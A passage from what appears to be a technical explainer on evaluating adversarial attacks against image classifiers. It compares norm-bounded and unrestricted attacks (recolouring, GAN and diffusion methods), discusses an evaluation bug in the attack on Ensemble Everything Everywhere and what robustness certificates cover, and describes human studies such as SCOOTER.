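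The two attacks also give opposite results for single-step adversarial training. It does better than normal training when measured by DeepFool's distances (0.306 against 0.176) but slightly worse when measured by the Carlini-Wagner distances (0.078 against 0.108). A successful change of a given size proves that the true distance is no larger, so the smaller distances are better evidence and most of DeepFool's 0.306 is overshoot.

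### From distances to a success rate

The output of a minimum-distance attack is easy to convert into a success rate at a chosen budget. Suppose an attack succeeds on all ten test images, and the L2 sizes of its changes are 0, 0.21, 0.38, 0.44, 0.47, 0.62, 0.80, 0.95, 1.30 and 2.10. The zero is for an image the model already misclassified. At a budget of 0.5, only the first five count as successes, so the success rate is 50% instead of 100%. At a budget of 1, the same list gives 80% without rerunning the attack.

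When an attack fails on an image, there is no distance to record. Pintor and colleagues set the distance to infinity for such images when they calculate medians, so the images count as failures at every budget. Leaving failed images out can make a poor attack look good. Carlini and Wagner compared several choices of f on MNIST and averaged the distances over successes only. For the hardest target, one choice had an average distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones. The choice they adopted had an average distance of 6.03 and succeeded on all of the images.

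As with any attack, the converted rate is only a lower limit on the true success rate, and the gap can be large. Croce and Hein attacked six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five L2 budgets each. Robust accuracy averaged over the 30 cases was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, robust accuracy was 91 points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack. FAB is their own method and isn't always the strongest attack. On a reduced version of ImageNet, average robust accuracy under L2 was 31.8% with PGD and 33.2% with FAB.

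Getting the whole curve from one run also saves time. With 100 restarts each on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took almost nine hours to cover five budgets, and FAB took under three and a half hours. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could be faster if it skipped images it had already broken at a smaller budget.

Results from a fixed-budget attack are harder to convert. PGD searches for the change that most increases the model's error within the budget, without minimizing the size of that change. A success at 16/255 therefore doesn't show whether a smaller change would also have worked. Results can be converted only to larger budgets, because an image that an attacker can break at 8/255 can also be broken at every larger budget in the same norm. The leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so it gets at least 26.29% of the images wrong at 16/255, but the reference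 result gives no upper limit on that share.

Attacks on undefended models can succeed with extremely small budgets. Pintor and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with an L-infinity budget of 0.0004, about a tenth of one colour step, and succeeded on 55.2% of the images. RobustBench's ImageNet budget is 39 times as large. An ordinary image file can't store a change of a tenth of a step, which is one reason to recheck an attack's output after saving it.

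### Budgets in different norms

The number after ε means nothing until the norm is known. For a change δ to an image with n colour values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when every value changes by the same amount. The table uses the right inequality to find the largest L2 size a change can have within a common L-infinity budget.

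| Image | Colour values | L-infinity budget | Largest L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

For CIFAR-10, 1.74 is about 3.5 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The ImageNet figure is larger, even though its L-infinity budget is half that of CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

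The L-infinity budget of 8/255 and the L2 budget of 0.5 each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing one colour value by half the scale, for example, fits the L2 budget but is 16 times the L-infinity budget. The L2 budget would have to be at least 1.74 to allow every change that the L-infinity budget allows, and at most 0.031 to allow only changes that the L-infinity budget also allows. A success rate under one budget is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate under the other.

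The choice of norm can reverse a ranking. These are the smallest median distances that Pintor and colleagues report for untargeted attacks on three defended CIFAR-10 models.

| Training | Median L-infinity distance | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity attacks | 0.032 (8.2/255) | 0.61 |
| Against L-infinity attacks, with extra unlabelled data | 0.040 (10.2/255) | 0.69 |
| Against L2 attacks | 0.024 (6.1/255) | 0.91 |

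The model trained against L2 attacks is the most robust of the three under L2 and the least robust under L-infinity. The contrast is greater on MNIST, where the model trained against L-infinity attacks has a larger median L-infinity distance than an undefended network (0.330 against 0.134) but a smaller median L2 distance (1.23 against 1.41). These two networks have different designs, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

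Converting a budget with the √n formula doesn't make two attacks equivalent. The formula converts a budget of 8/255 to an L2 budget of 1.74, the largest L2 size such a change can have. For all three CIFAR-10 models in the table, the median L2 distance is below 1.74 even for targeted attacks (1.03, 1.21 and 1.38), so an L2 attacker with that budget could force a chosen wrong answer on more than half of the images. At the original 8/255, untargeted attacks on the second model succeed only 40.5% of the time. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, but the converted budget would again make them look easier.

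For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the limit that a defence claims to withstand. Their example is a defence that claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5. Fooling it with L-infinity changes below 0.1 doesn't refute the claim, because such changes to an MNIST digit can have an L2 size of up to 2.8. The attack is still useful research, since it may show that the defence has little practical value.

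### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

An attack can also leave the permitted set by accident. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence named Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds the stack to one network. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax normalises these scores and takes the third-highest for each class, so that one or two fooled layers can't determine the prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed high robust accuracy at 8/255 without adversarial training.

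Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it with AutoAttack. Its accuracy under attack was 61.8% on 100 CIFAR-10 test images and 47.9% on 100 CIFAR-100 test images. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table is lower, at 42.66%.

They had reasons to doubt these numbers. The noise and the CrossMax rule made the loss surface so spiky that gradients were a poor guide for attacks. They also tested the original evaluation code by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The code passed this test only 60% of the time. The defence had seemed to pass a different check, because an attack with no size limit could turn a blank image into one with features of a chosen class. That suggested gradients were useful for large changes, but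 didn't show whether they were useful for changes within 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows the accuracies from the first version of their paper, from November 2024.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
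| Adding gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding further PGD steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Adding repeated rounds of those steps | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The bottom row seemed to show that the defence had almost no robustness. But Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its budget. Within each round, the PGD code correctly kept the change to 8/255 from the image it received. The next round, however, received the altered image instead of the original, and measured a fresh 8/255 from there. After n rounds the total change could be as large as

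n · 8/255

When Fort reran the code, the largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. The default 20 rounds allow changes of up to 160/255. One altered image in his note differs from the original by 83/255 and is clearly damaged. Zhang confirmed the error by email in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the paper's senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later.

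The near-zero accuracies were therefore measured at a much larger size limit than 8/255. By the sixteenth round, the attack could have moved each colour value by up to 128 steps, enough to turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100 at that limit. Some images may have been misclassified in an early round after a much smaller change, but the published accuracies don't separate them from the rest.

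In the corrected paper, Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The bug had therefore exaggerated the effect of their attack by between 7 and 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 correction matters more for judging the defence, because it raises the share of images on which the model withstands the attack from almost none to one in seven.

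The main finding holds within the correct budget. The attack still lowers accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, so AutoAttack had overstated the defence's robustness by at least 51 and 34 percentage points. The first version already contained good evidence of this, because Fort traced the error to the repeated rounds, which come after the stages that had lowered accuracy to 27.5% and 19.5%. The next stage's result of 12.5% on CIFAR-100 is less certain. It is below the corrected 14%, which may be due to ordinary variation between runs (about two points) or to the same error, since that stage also started from altered images.

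Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness, and reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own attack with the 8/255 limit enforced. That figure comes from a stronger model, which combines all 54 layers of the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues attacked a version based on a public demonstration notebook. Fort adds that some successful changes within 8/255 altered what a lecture audience saw, so he doubts that all of them should count against the model. The difference between his figure and the corrected 14% could come from the model, the attack or both, and only running the same attack on both models would show which.

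## What replaces the size limit in unrestricted attacks

Unrestricted attacks drop only the norm limit on pixel changes. With no limit at all, an attacker could submit a real photograph of another class, so researchers replace the norm with a different limit. They may allow only colour changes, for example, or only images that a particular image generator can produce.

An unrestricted attack's permitted set usually overlaps a norm-bounded one without containing it. For example, an unrestricted attack might allow any recolouring of a photograph of an orange, while a norm-bounded attack allows any image within 8/255 of the photograph (the ε-ball). These sets overlap only slightly, because few recolourings are faint enough to fit the budget, and most small pixel changes, such as a fine speckle, are not recolourings. Researchers choose the budget so that people would still call every image in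 the ε-ball an orange. Some recolourings would not be recognised as oranges, since an orange that has turned yellow may pass for a lemon.

A picture of two grey pixels is small enough to count the images that a norm-bounded attack and a recolouring attack have in common. Both pixels start at brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. A norm-bounded attacker with a limit of 8 steps can set each pixel anywhere from 92 to 108, which gives 17 × 17 = 289 images. A recolouring attacker can choose any brightness but must give both pixels the same one, because they started out the same. That gives 256 images, of which 17 are also in the norm-bounded set. If a model fails whenever the two pixels differ by more than 10 steps, only the norm-bounded attacker can succeed. If the model instead fails whenever both pixels are brighter than 150, only the recolouring attacker can. The recolouring attack's success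 rate can therefore be higher or lower than the norm-bounded attack's, even if both attackers search perfectly.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) formally defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the model classifies differently from people. Every norm-bounded adversarial example meets this definition, so an attacker who could search all such images would do at least as well as a norm-bounded one. Each attack below searches only some of these images.

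### Recolouring and texture transfer

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2020) presents one attack that changes colours and another that changes textures. The colour attack, cAdv, uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs, given the lightness of each pixel and a few coloured dots as hints. cAdv uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the target class. Because it leaves the lightness unchanged, it cannot brighten even one pixel, which a norm-bounded attack can do within its size limit.

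cAdv also tries to keep the colours believable. Roads are nearly always grey but an umbrella can be any colour, and the colouring network's own uncertainty shows where a change would look natural. The attack starts with 50 hints copied from the original picture in areas where the network is most certain, which leaves the other areas freer to change. When Bhattad and colleagues gave no hints and altered the colouring network itself, the colours became unrealistic. In one picture a grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, which is a fish.

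The texture attack, tAdv, borrows texture from a photograph of the target class. It changes the victim image's pixels directly so that correlations between features in a standard network move towards those of the photograph, with a small extra push towards the target class. The permitted set is hard to define because the method could in principle produce a very wide range of images. The main limit is that the attacker stops early, after either one round of 14 optimisation steps or at most three rounds.

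Bhattad and colleagues ran both attacks white-box and targeted on three undefended ImageNet networks, using images from ten clearly different classes. Success rates were 98% to 100%. The average L-infinity size of the changes was 0.43 to 0.49 for cAdv (roughly 27 to 31 times RobustBench's ImageNet budget) and 0.20 to 0.32 for tAdv (roughly 13 to 20 times). But dropping the size limit added almost nothing to the success rate against an undefended model, since the older attacks they ran for comparison, which make much smaller changes, also succeeded on 99% to 100% of images for the same ResNet-50 network.

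When given the images made for ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 misclassified 10% to 19% of the cAdv images and 2% to 7% of the tAdv images, compared with 1.4% for the small-change attacks. Even the success rate of cAdv, the colour attack, was far below the 99% it had reached with full access to an undefended model.

Some unrestricted attacks allow only a small set of changes. A 2018 method by Hosseini and Poovendran shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture at once, so the attacker chooses only two numbers. When Bhattad and colleagues used it for targeted attacks on ImageNet, it succeeded 1.2% of the time. In a later white-box test of the untargeted version, an undefended ResNet-18 misclassified 93.4% of images, up from 16.1% before the attack. The two tests used different images and models, but they suggest that a small set of allowed changes can be enough to cause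 some wrong answer and almost useless for causing the attacker's chosen one.

### Natural Color Fool

That later test comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, who wanted recolourings that would fool models the attacker can't inspect. Their attack first divides the picture into regions such as sky, car or mountain. For each kind of region it picks a set of colours from a library, which holds 20 real colour distributions for each of 150 kinds. It mixes these in proportion to the area of each region, and then recolours the picture to match the mixture with the formula

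x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

where x is the colour of a pixel, μ is the picture's average colour, μ_H is the average colour of the mixture and T is a 3 by 3 matrix. The matrix and the new average together have only 12 numbers, and they determine the colour change everywhere in the picture. Two pixels that start with the same colour always end with the same colour, as in the two-pixel example.

The attacker tries 50 random mixtures on a substitute model and keeps the one that comes closest to causing an error, or that causes the most confident error. They then adjust the matrix T for 15 steps, repeat the whole procedure ten times and keep the best result. The adjustment has a budget of ε = 0.2, but this limits the entries of T rather than the size of the pixel changes, so listing it in a table next to 4/255 would compare two unrelated quantities.

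The colour library limits how far the attack can alter an image, much as ε does for a norm-bounded attack, and it has a large effect on the success rate. With Inception-v3 as the substitute model, 57.7% of the altered images fooled ResNet-18 when the attack used the full library, compared with 24.6% when it used none.

Yuan and colleagues tested images made with Inception-v3 on 11 defended models. Some of the defences filter the image before classification, and others use adversarial training. The untargeted recolouring attack had an average success rate of 48.1%, compared with 22.8% to 38.1% for five other colour attacks, including cAdv. These averages include images that the models misclassify without any attack, about 16% on average, so the weakest attack was only 6 or 7 points above that baseline. The comparison included no norm-bounded attack, so it shows that this method transferred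 better than other recolouring methods, but not how it would compare with a norm-bounded one.

The filters' results show how much depends on what the attack changes. All of these figures are for the same VGG-19 network.

| Filter before VGG-19 | Errors without attack | Errors under Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 57.7% |
| JPEG compression | 17.4% | 62.6% |
| Learned compression (ComDefend) | 28.2% | 73.5% |
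| Learned purification (NRP) | 16.8% | 66.2% |
| Conversion to grey | 26.7% | 37.9% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that several filters made their attack more successful. But for the two compression methods, errors rose about as much without an attack as with one, so these two filters seem mostly to have damaged the pictures. Converting the image to grey discards most of what a colour attack changes, and it left the error rate under attack only 11 points above the ordinary rate, but it would do little to stop an attack that alters brightness.

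### Changing an image's style statistics

A norm-bounded attack won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet, which drew 1,559 teams. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes the winning entry, which chose a separate L-infinity budget for each image. The competition was unrestricted because its rules set no budget. Human referees scored the images on quality and gave no credit if the meaning had changed, so a small change was a good strategy.

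Liu and colleagues also built an attack without a pixel norm. A network encodes the picture as a stack of feature maps, and the attack changes the mean and spread of each map, which mostly affects colour and texture. A second network turns the changed maps back into a picture. A penalty on changes in content helps keep the objects recognisable. This attack also has a budget, since it can multiply or divide each mean and spread by at most 3.5. The attacker raises the limit in five steps and stops when a held-out model's confidence in the correct class falls below a threshold.

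The images were made on an ensemble of three undefended networks, the budgets were chosen using three others, and the results were tested on ten models. All the attacks in the table are untargeted. The norm-bounded transfer attack could use budgets of up to 20/255.

| Model | No attack | White-box PGD, 4/255 | Norm-bounded transfer | Unrestricted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 66.9% | 35.7% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
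| Free adversarial training | 77.3% | 40.6% | 73.0% | 35.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained with denoising layers | 80.3% | 52.2% | 78.1% | 47.8% |
| RVT-Tiny, no adversarial training | 96.7% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 33.6% |
| EfficientNet, no adversarial training | 99.5% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| Swin-L, no adversarial training | 99.1% | 0.0% | 58.7% | 61.8% |

Norm-bounded transfer reduced the accuracy of the three adversarially trained models by no more than 4.3 points, while the unrestricted attack reduced it by between 32 and 42 points. Two other adversarially trained models had similar results. A sixth, which was trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, also lost the most accuracy under the unrestricted attack but was less resistant to norm-bounded transfer.

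The norm-bounded transfer attack did more damage than the unrestricted one on all four of the models Liu and colleagues tested that had no adversarial training. Which attack did more damage therefore depended on the model, as in the two-pixel example.

The attacker's access to the model mattered at least as much as the permitted set. White-box PGD at only 4/255 lowered the adversarially trained models' accuracy to within about 7 points of their accuracy under the unrestricted attack. Norm-bounded attacks substantially reduced these models' accuracy only when the images were not made on other networks, so comparing just the two transfer columns would make such attacks look harmless.

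### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues' attack generates images from scratch, so there is no original image to measure a distance from. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that another can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes a class y and a list of random numbers z, the latent code, and produces a picture g(z, y) of that class. They used this early design for MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN) and faces sorted by gender (CelebA).

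The attack searches for a latent code that gives a picture of class y which the target model assigns to class y*. It minimises the sum of three terms, with weights λ₁ and λ₂:

−log f(y* | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y))

Here f is the probability from the model under attack and m is the length of the latent code. The first term pushes that model towards the target class. The second keeps the code near a random starting point z⁰, so that the search doesn't produce the same picture every time. The third uses a separate classifier c, trained with the generator, to keep the picture in its intended class. The ε in this formula again doesn't limit pixels.

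The classifier c can be wrong, so Song and colleagues had crowd workers check the pictures. Five workers labelled each picture, and it counted as a success only if a majority gave it the intended class.

| Adversarially trained model | Untargeted PGD | PGD budget | Targeted, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 0.3 | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 0.03 | 84.2% |
| CelebA (gender) | 20.5% | 0.03 | 91.1% |

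The success rates for generated images are all above 84%. Adding a little adversarial noise raised the SVHN rate to 91.6% but lowered the CelebA rate to 86.7%. Song and colleagues state that these results are not directly comparable with the PGD results, because the PGD attacks are untargeted and limited to small changes. PGD also has to fool the classifier with particular test images, while the generator can keep producing new ones. On CelebA, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer.

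A generator can only produce the images it has learned to make. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two effects of this on an earlier GAN attack. The latent code has far fewer numbers than the image, which narrows the search, and the GAN can't reproduce a given photograph exactly, so the picture differs from the original before the attack begins. The 2026 method as much as doubles the number of dimensions in the search and reduces the reconstruction error. If attacks on the same model succeeded more often after such a change, the increase would be evidence about the set of images the attack is permitted to use.

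### What a robustness certificate covers

Song and colleagues also attacked two certified MNIST models. For a certified image x with correct class y and radius r, the certificate proves that

C(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r

At a radius of 0.1, the more robust model had a certificate for 94.2% of the test images, so no attack within that radius could succeed on more than 5.8% of them. Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted attack images for each digit and model, to match the untargeted certificates. They also ran PGD with budgets large enough to reach a similar success rate.

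| Certified model | Most that any attack within 0.1 could achieve | PGD with a larger budget | Generated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.0% at 0.31 | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 83.5% at 0.2 | 88.8% |

The 88.8% and the 5.8% are compatible because the certificate covers only images within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from a certified image. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels almost white, so the distance is close to 1, ten times the radius. A new digit in different handwriting is just as far away. To refute the certificate, an attacker would have to find a misclassified image within 0.1 of a certified one. Song and colleagues also say that their result doesn't mean the defence is broken.

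The PGD column shows that a norm-bounded attack can also get past a certificate if its budget is larger. Doubling the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the attack's success rate against Kolter and Wong's model from at most 5.8% to 83.5%, although the larger changes were easier to see.

The 88.8% is also an unusual success rate. Song and colleagues tested only pictures that already fooled the model, and the percentage is the share in which crowd workers still saw the intended digit.

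Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar test on ImageNet classes. They used StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for style (the viewpoint, furniture and colours of a bedroom, for instance) and for random fine detail. The attacker changes these controls in small steps until the classifier makes a mistake, which took fewer than ten steps on average. The certified model takes a vote over many copies of an image with random noise added, and its certificate covers small L2 changes. It classified 63.1% of clean images correctly, 37.8% of those with altered detail and 21.7% of those with altered style.

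Poursaeed and colleagues write that their attack can break the certified defence. But they report no error within the certified radius, and they say that their altered images are far from the originals in L2 and other norms. The test shows that the certificate doesn't extend to changes of style, which were never part of its guarantee.

### Changes inside a diffusion model

Most of the recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models, which many current image tools also use to generate pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it over many steps, so an attacker can interfere at many points.

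*AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, presents a white-box, untargeted attack that can start from noise alone or from a photograph. At each step, the diffusion model removes some noise, and a short PGD attack then pushes the result towards a misclassification. When starting from a photograph, the method first marks the region the classifier relies on most, usually the main object. After each PGD attack, it blends the result with a noisy copy of the photograph, so that the object stays close to the original while the background is free to change.

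Each PGD attack has an L2 limit that shrinks as the noise decreases. The limit starts over at every step, so it does not cap the total change to the image. The same thing happened by accident in the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

Chen and colleagues compare their results with reference results from RobustBench in a table showing the accuracy of three adversarially trained ImageNet models. The middle column of results is for a version of Liu and colleagues' norm-bounded attack, which Chen and colleagues ran in a white-box setting with budgets that increase in steps.

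| Model | Reference, L-infinity 4/255 | PGD with increasing budget | AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, best on the leaderboard at the time | 34.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 29.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

AdvDiffuser appears to have lowered the first model's accuracy from 38.1% to 0.5%. But PGD with a larger budget lowered it to 2.5%, so most of the fall doesn't depend on the diffusion model. The diffusion model mainly makes the change less visible. AdvDiffuser's pictures were closer to the originals on three measures of visual similarity, though not in L-infinity distance.

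The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues label them as attack success rates, but the figure for an undefended model is 0.27%, which makes sense only as remaining accuracy. If so, AdvDiffuser left one defended model with 9.8% accuracy, compared with a reference result of 82.3% at an L2 budget of 0.5. The PGD attack with increasing budgets left 83.0%, so it was slightly weaker than the norm-bounded evaluation used for the reference result.

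CIFAR-10 models trained on AdvDiffuser's images were also compared with a public model trained against L2 attacks. ReColorAdv changes an image's colours, and the perceptual attack limits how much an image can change according to a learned measure of visual similarity.

| Attack | Accuracy after training on AdvDiffuser images | Accuracy after training against L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 90.2% |
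| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8.0% | 33.4% |
| L2, budget 1 | 7.8% | 38.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| Perceptual attack | 35.6% | 0.0% |

The L2-trained model is far more robust to both norm-bounded attacks than the model trained on AdvDiffuser's images, but it has no robustness to the perceptual attack. The AdvDiffuser-trained model shows the opposite pattern. The two are almost equally robust to recolouring, so the benefit of training against a norm-bounded attack can carry over to some unrestricted attacks. Overall, robustness to one permitted set does not reliably predict robustness to another, in either direction.

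Newer methods mostly differ in where they make the change and how they preserve the picture. *DiffAttack*, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes as the first diffusion attack, runs the generating process backwards to find a latent code for a photograph, then changes the code to mislead the classifier. The diffusion model's internal attention maps record how parts of the picture relate to each other and to the text description. The attack preserves the maps that relate parts of the picture to each other, to keep its layout, and disturbs those that relate the picture to the description. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of how people judge such images, describes these maps as replacing the usual norm-based constraint.

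*ScoreAdv* (2025) is a targeted method that steers the image towards the chosen wrong class at every noise-removal step. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats resemblance to the original and success against the classifier as conflicting aims. Shifting the balance towards success is similar to raising ε, but there is no standard unit for reporting the shift.

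### Goals, access and limits

The success rates in this section are historical, dating from 2018 to about 2023. The strongest ImageNet model in AdvDiffuser's test has a reference accuracy of 38.1%, while RobustBench's current leader has 59.68%. The experimental conditions still help in judging newer results, because the same differences in goal and access can occur with any of these methods.

| Attack | Goal | Access | Model used to make the images | Remaining limits |
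|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | Targeted | White-box; also tested by transfer | The attacked model; ResNet-50 for transfer | Fixed lightness, colour hints, the colouring network |
| tAdv | Targeted | White-box; also tested by transfer | The attacked model; ResNet-50 for transfer | Texture source, weights, number of steps |
| Natural Color Fool, defended models | Untargeted | Transfer | Inception-v3 | Colour library, 0.2 on matrix entries |
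| Liu and colleagues, style attack | Untargeted | Transfer | Three networks, with three more to set budgets | Factor of 3.5 on style statistics, content penalty |
| Song and colleagues, adversarially trained models | Targeted | White-box | The attacked model | The generator's range, distance from the starting code |
| Song and colleagues, certified models | Untargeted | White-box | The attacked model | The generator's range, distance from the starting code |
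| AdvDiffuser | Untargeted | White-box | The attacked model | L2 limit per step, object mask, the diffusion model |

RobustBench's reference results are untargeted and white-box. Only AdvDiffuser and the test of certified models by Song and colleagues match them in both respects. The certified test used newly generated digits, so AdvDiffuser's attack on existing photographs is the closest match in the table.

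## Whether the altered image still counts

Most of the success rates in the previous section count wrong answers, but if a recoloured orange passes for a lemon, a model that answers "lemon" hasn't made a mistake.

Norm-bounded evaluations rely on ε to keep the attack from changing the correct answer. RobustBench's budgets, for example, should be small enough to do this, so evaluators don't normally look at the altered images. Without a size limit, somebody has to test whether the correct answer has changed.

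Researchers test altered images in different ways. In a label test, people name the object in the picture. In an imperceptibility test, people judge whether somebody has altered the picture. An image-quality score replaces people with a program that measures how closely the altered images resemble real ones. An image can pass one test and fail another:

| Altered image | People give the original label | People don't notice the change |
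|---|---|---|
| A car on a road that has turned purple | Yes | No |
| An orange that has become a convincing lemon | No | Yes |

A quality score might rate either picture highly, depending on what it measures.

Only the label test decides whether an altered image is an adversarial example. The car on the purple road is one if the model misclassifies it, but the lemon isn't, because it fails that test. Whether the change goes unnoticed matters if a person will look at the image before the model's answer takes effect, and much less if nobody will.

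### Counting valid successes

Suppose that 90% of an attack's images fool the model, and that people give the original label to 60% of the same images. Neither number is the rate of valid successes. If a is the share that fool the model, b the share that keep their label, and v the share that do both, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ v ≤ min(a, b)

Here v lies between 50% and 60%. Out of 100 images, 90 fool the model and 60 keep their label. At most 10 of those 60 don't fool the model, so between 50 and 60 images do both. The table shows three cases with these same two rates.

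| Out of 100 images | Fool the model and keep the label | Fool the model only | Keep the label only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Largest overlap | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

Multiplying the rates gives the 54% in the middle row, which is right only if fooling the model and keeping the label are independent. They probably aren't, because a drastic change is more likely both to fool the model and to change what people see, which would push the true figure towards 50%. The range can also be much wider than ten points. With rates of 50% and 40%, the share of valid successes could be anything from zero to 40%.

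Recording both results for each image removes the uncertainty. Multiplying the two rates is also exact if people see only a random sample of the images that fooled the model, because the 60% then describes only those images. Song and colleagues had crowd workers label images of this kind in the test of certified models.

Separate averages sometimes can't be combined. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres* (Naderi, Goli and Kasaei, 2021) presents an untargeted attack that warps a picture as if the camera had moved. The paper reports an average success rate of 93.5% in human evaluation on two datasets, and an average fall in model accuracy of 73% on six. The human evaluation didn't cover four of the six datasets, so even the upper and lower limits above don't apply to these two averages.

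A label test also needs unaltered images as a control. If people give the expected label to only 95% of the originals, the attack isn't responsible for every label they miss on the altered versions.

### What SCOOTER measured

The largest of these human studies, *SCOOTER*, begins with a definition that combines the label and imperceptibility tests. It applies to an original image x that has exactly one correct label and that the model f classifies correctly. An altered version x′, made without a norm limit on pixel changes, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

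1. People's most common label for x′ is the same as for x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label from that one.
3. People's average ratings of how real the altered and original images look differ by no more than a tolerance Δ.

Each image must have only one correct label. Otherwise, if a photograph showed both a ski and an alp, an attacker could move the model from one correct answer to the other and count that as a success. The third condition compares altered images with their source collection, not with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old and badly lit, so an altered image may have those faults too. The definition excludes attacks that generate a picture from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

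The researchers tested six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. On RobustBench it was the most robust ResNet-50 against untargeted L-infinity attacks at 4/255. They chose it over an undefended network so that small pixel changes alone would rarely fool it. All six attacks had full access to the model, and the three that change colours were untargeted.

The team selected 2,966 source photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Each shows a single ImageNet object and has no watermark, filter or other visible edit. The model also had to classify each photograph correctly, and the team took the ones in each class on which the model was most confident. The success rates may therefore be lower than on ordinary test images, and they can't be converted into a robust accuracy for the full ImageNet test.

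The study collected complete ratings from 346 participants, each of whom judged the output of one attack. Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 successful adversarial images, drawn at random, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Before starting, participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The team also excluded anyone who failed two or more of six attention checks hidden among the images. Of 599 people invited, 253 didn't reach the final sample, most because they failed the preliminary tests.

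### Why no significant difference is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between the average realism ratings of altered and unaltered images does not by itself show that the altered images look real. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures how strongly the data contradict that assumption. With few raters or widely scattered ratings, the test may miss a real difference, so an attack could pass because the study was small.

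SCOOTER used an equivalence test, which begins with the opposite assumption, that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than 0.2. One test has to reject a gap (real minus altered) below −0.2 and another a gap above +0.2, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to fit between −0.2 and +0.2.

These invented results both have an estimated gap of 0.1:

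| 90% confidence interval for the gap | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 to 0.70 | No significant difference | Fails |
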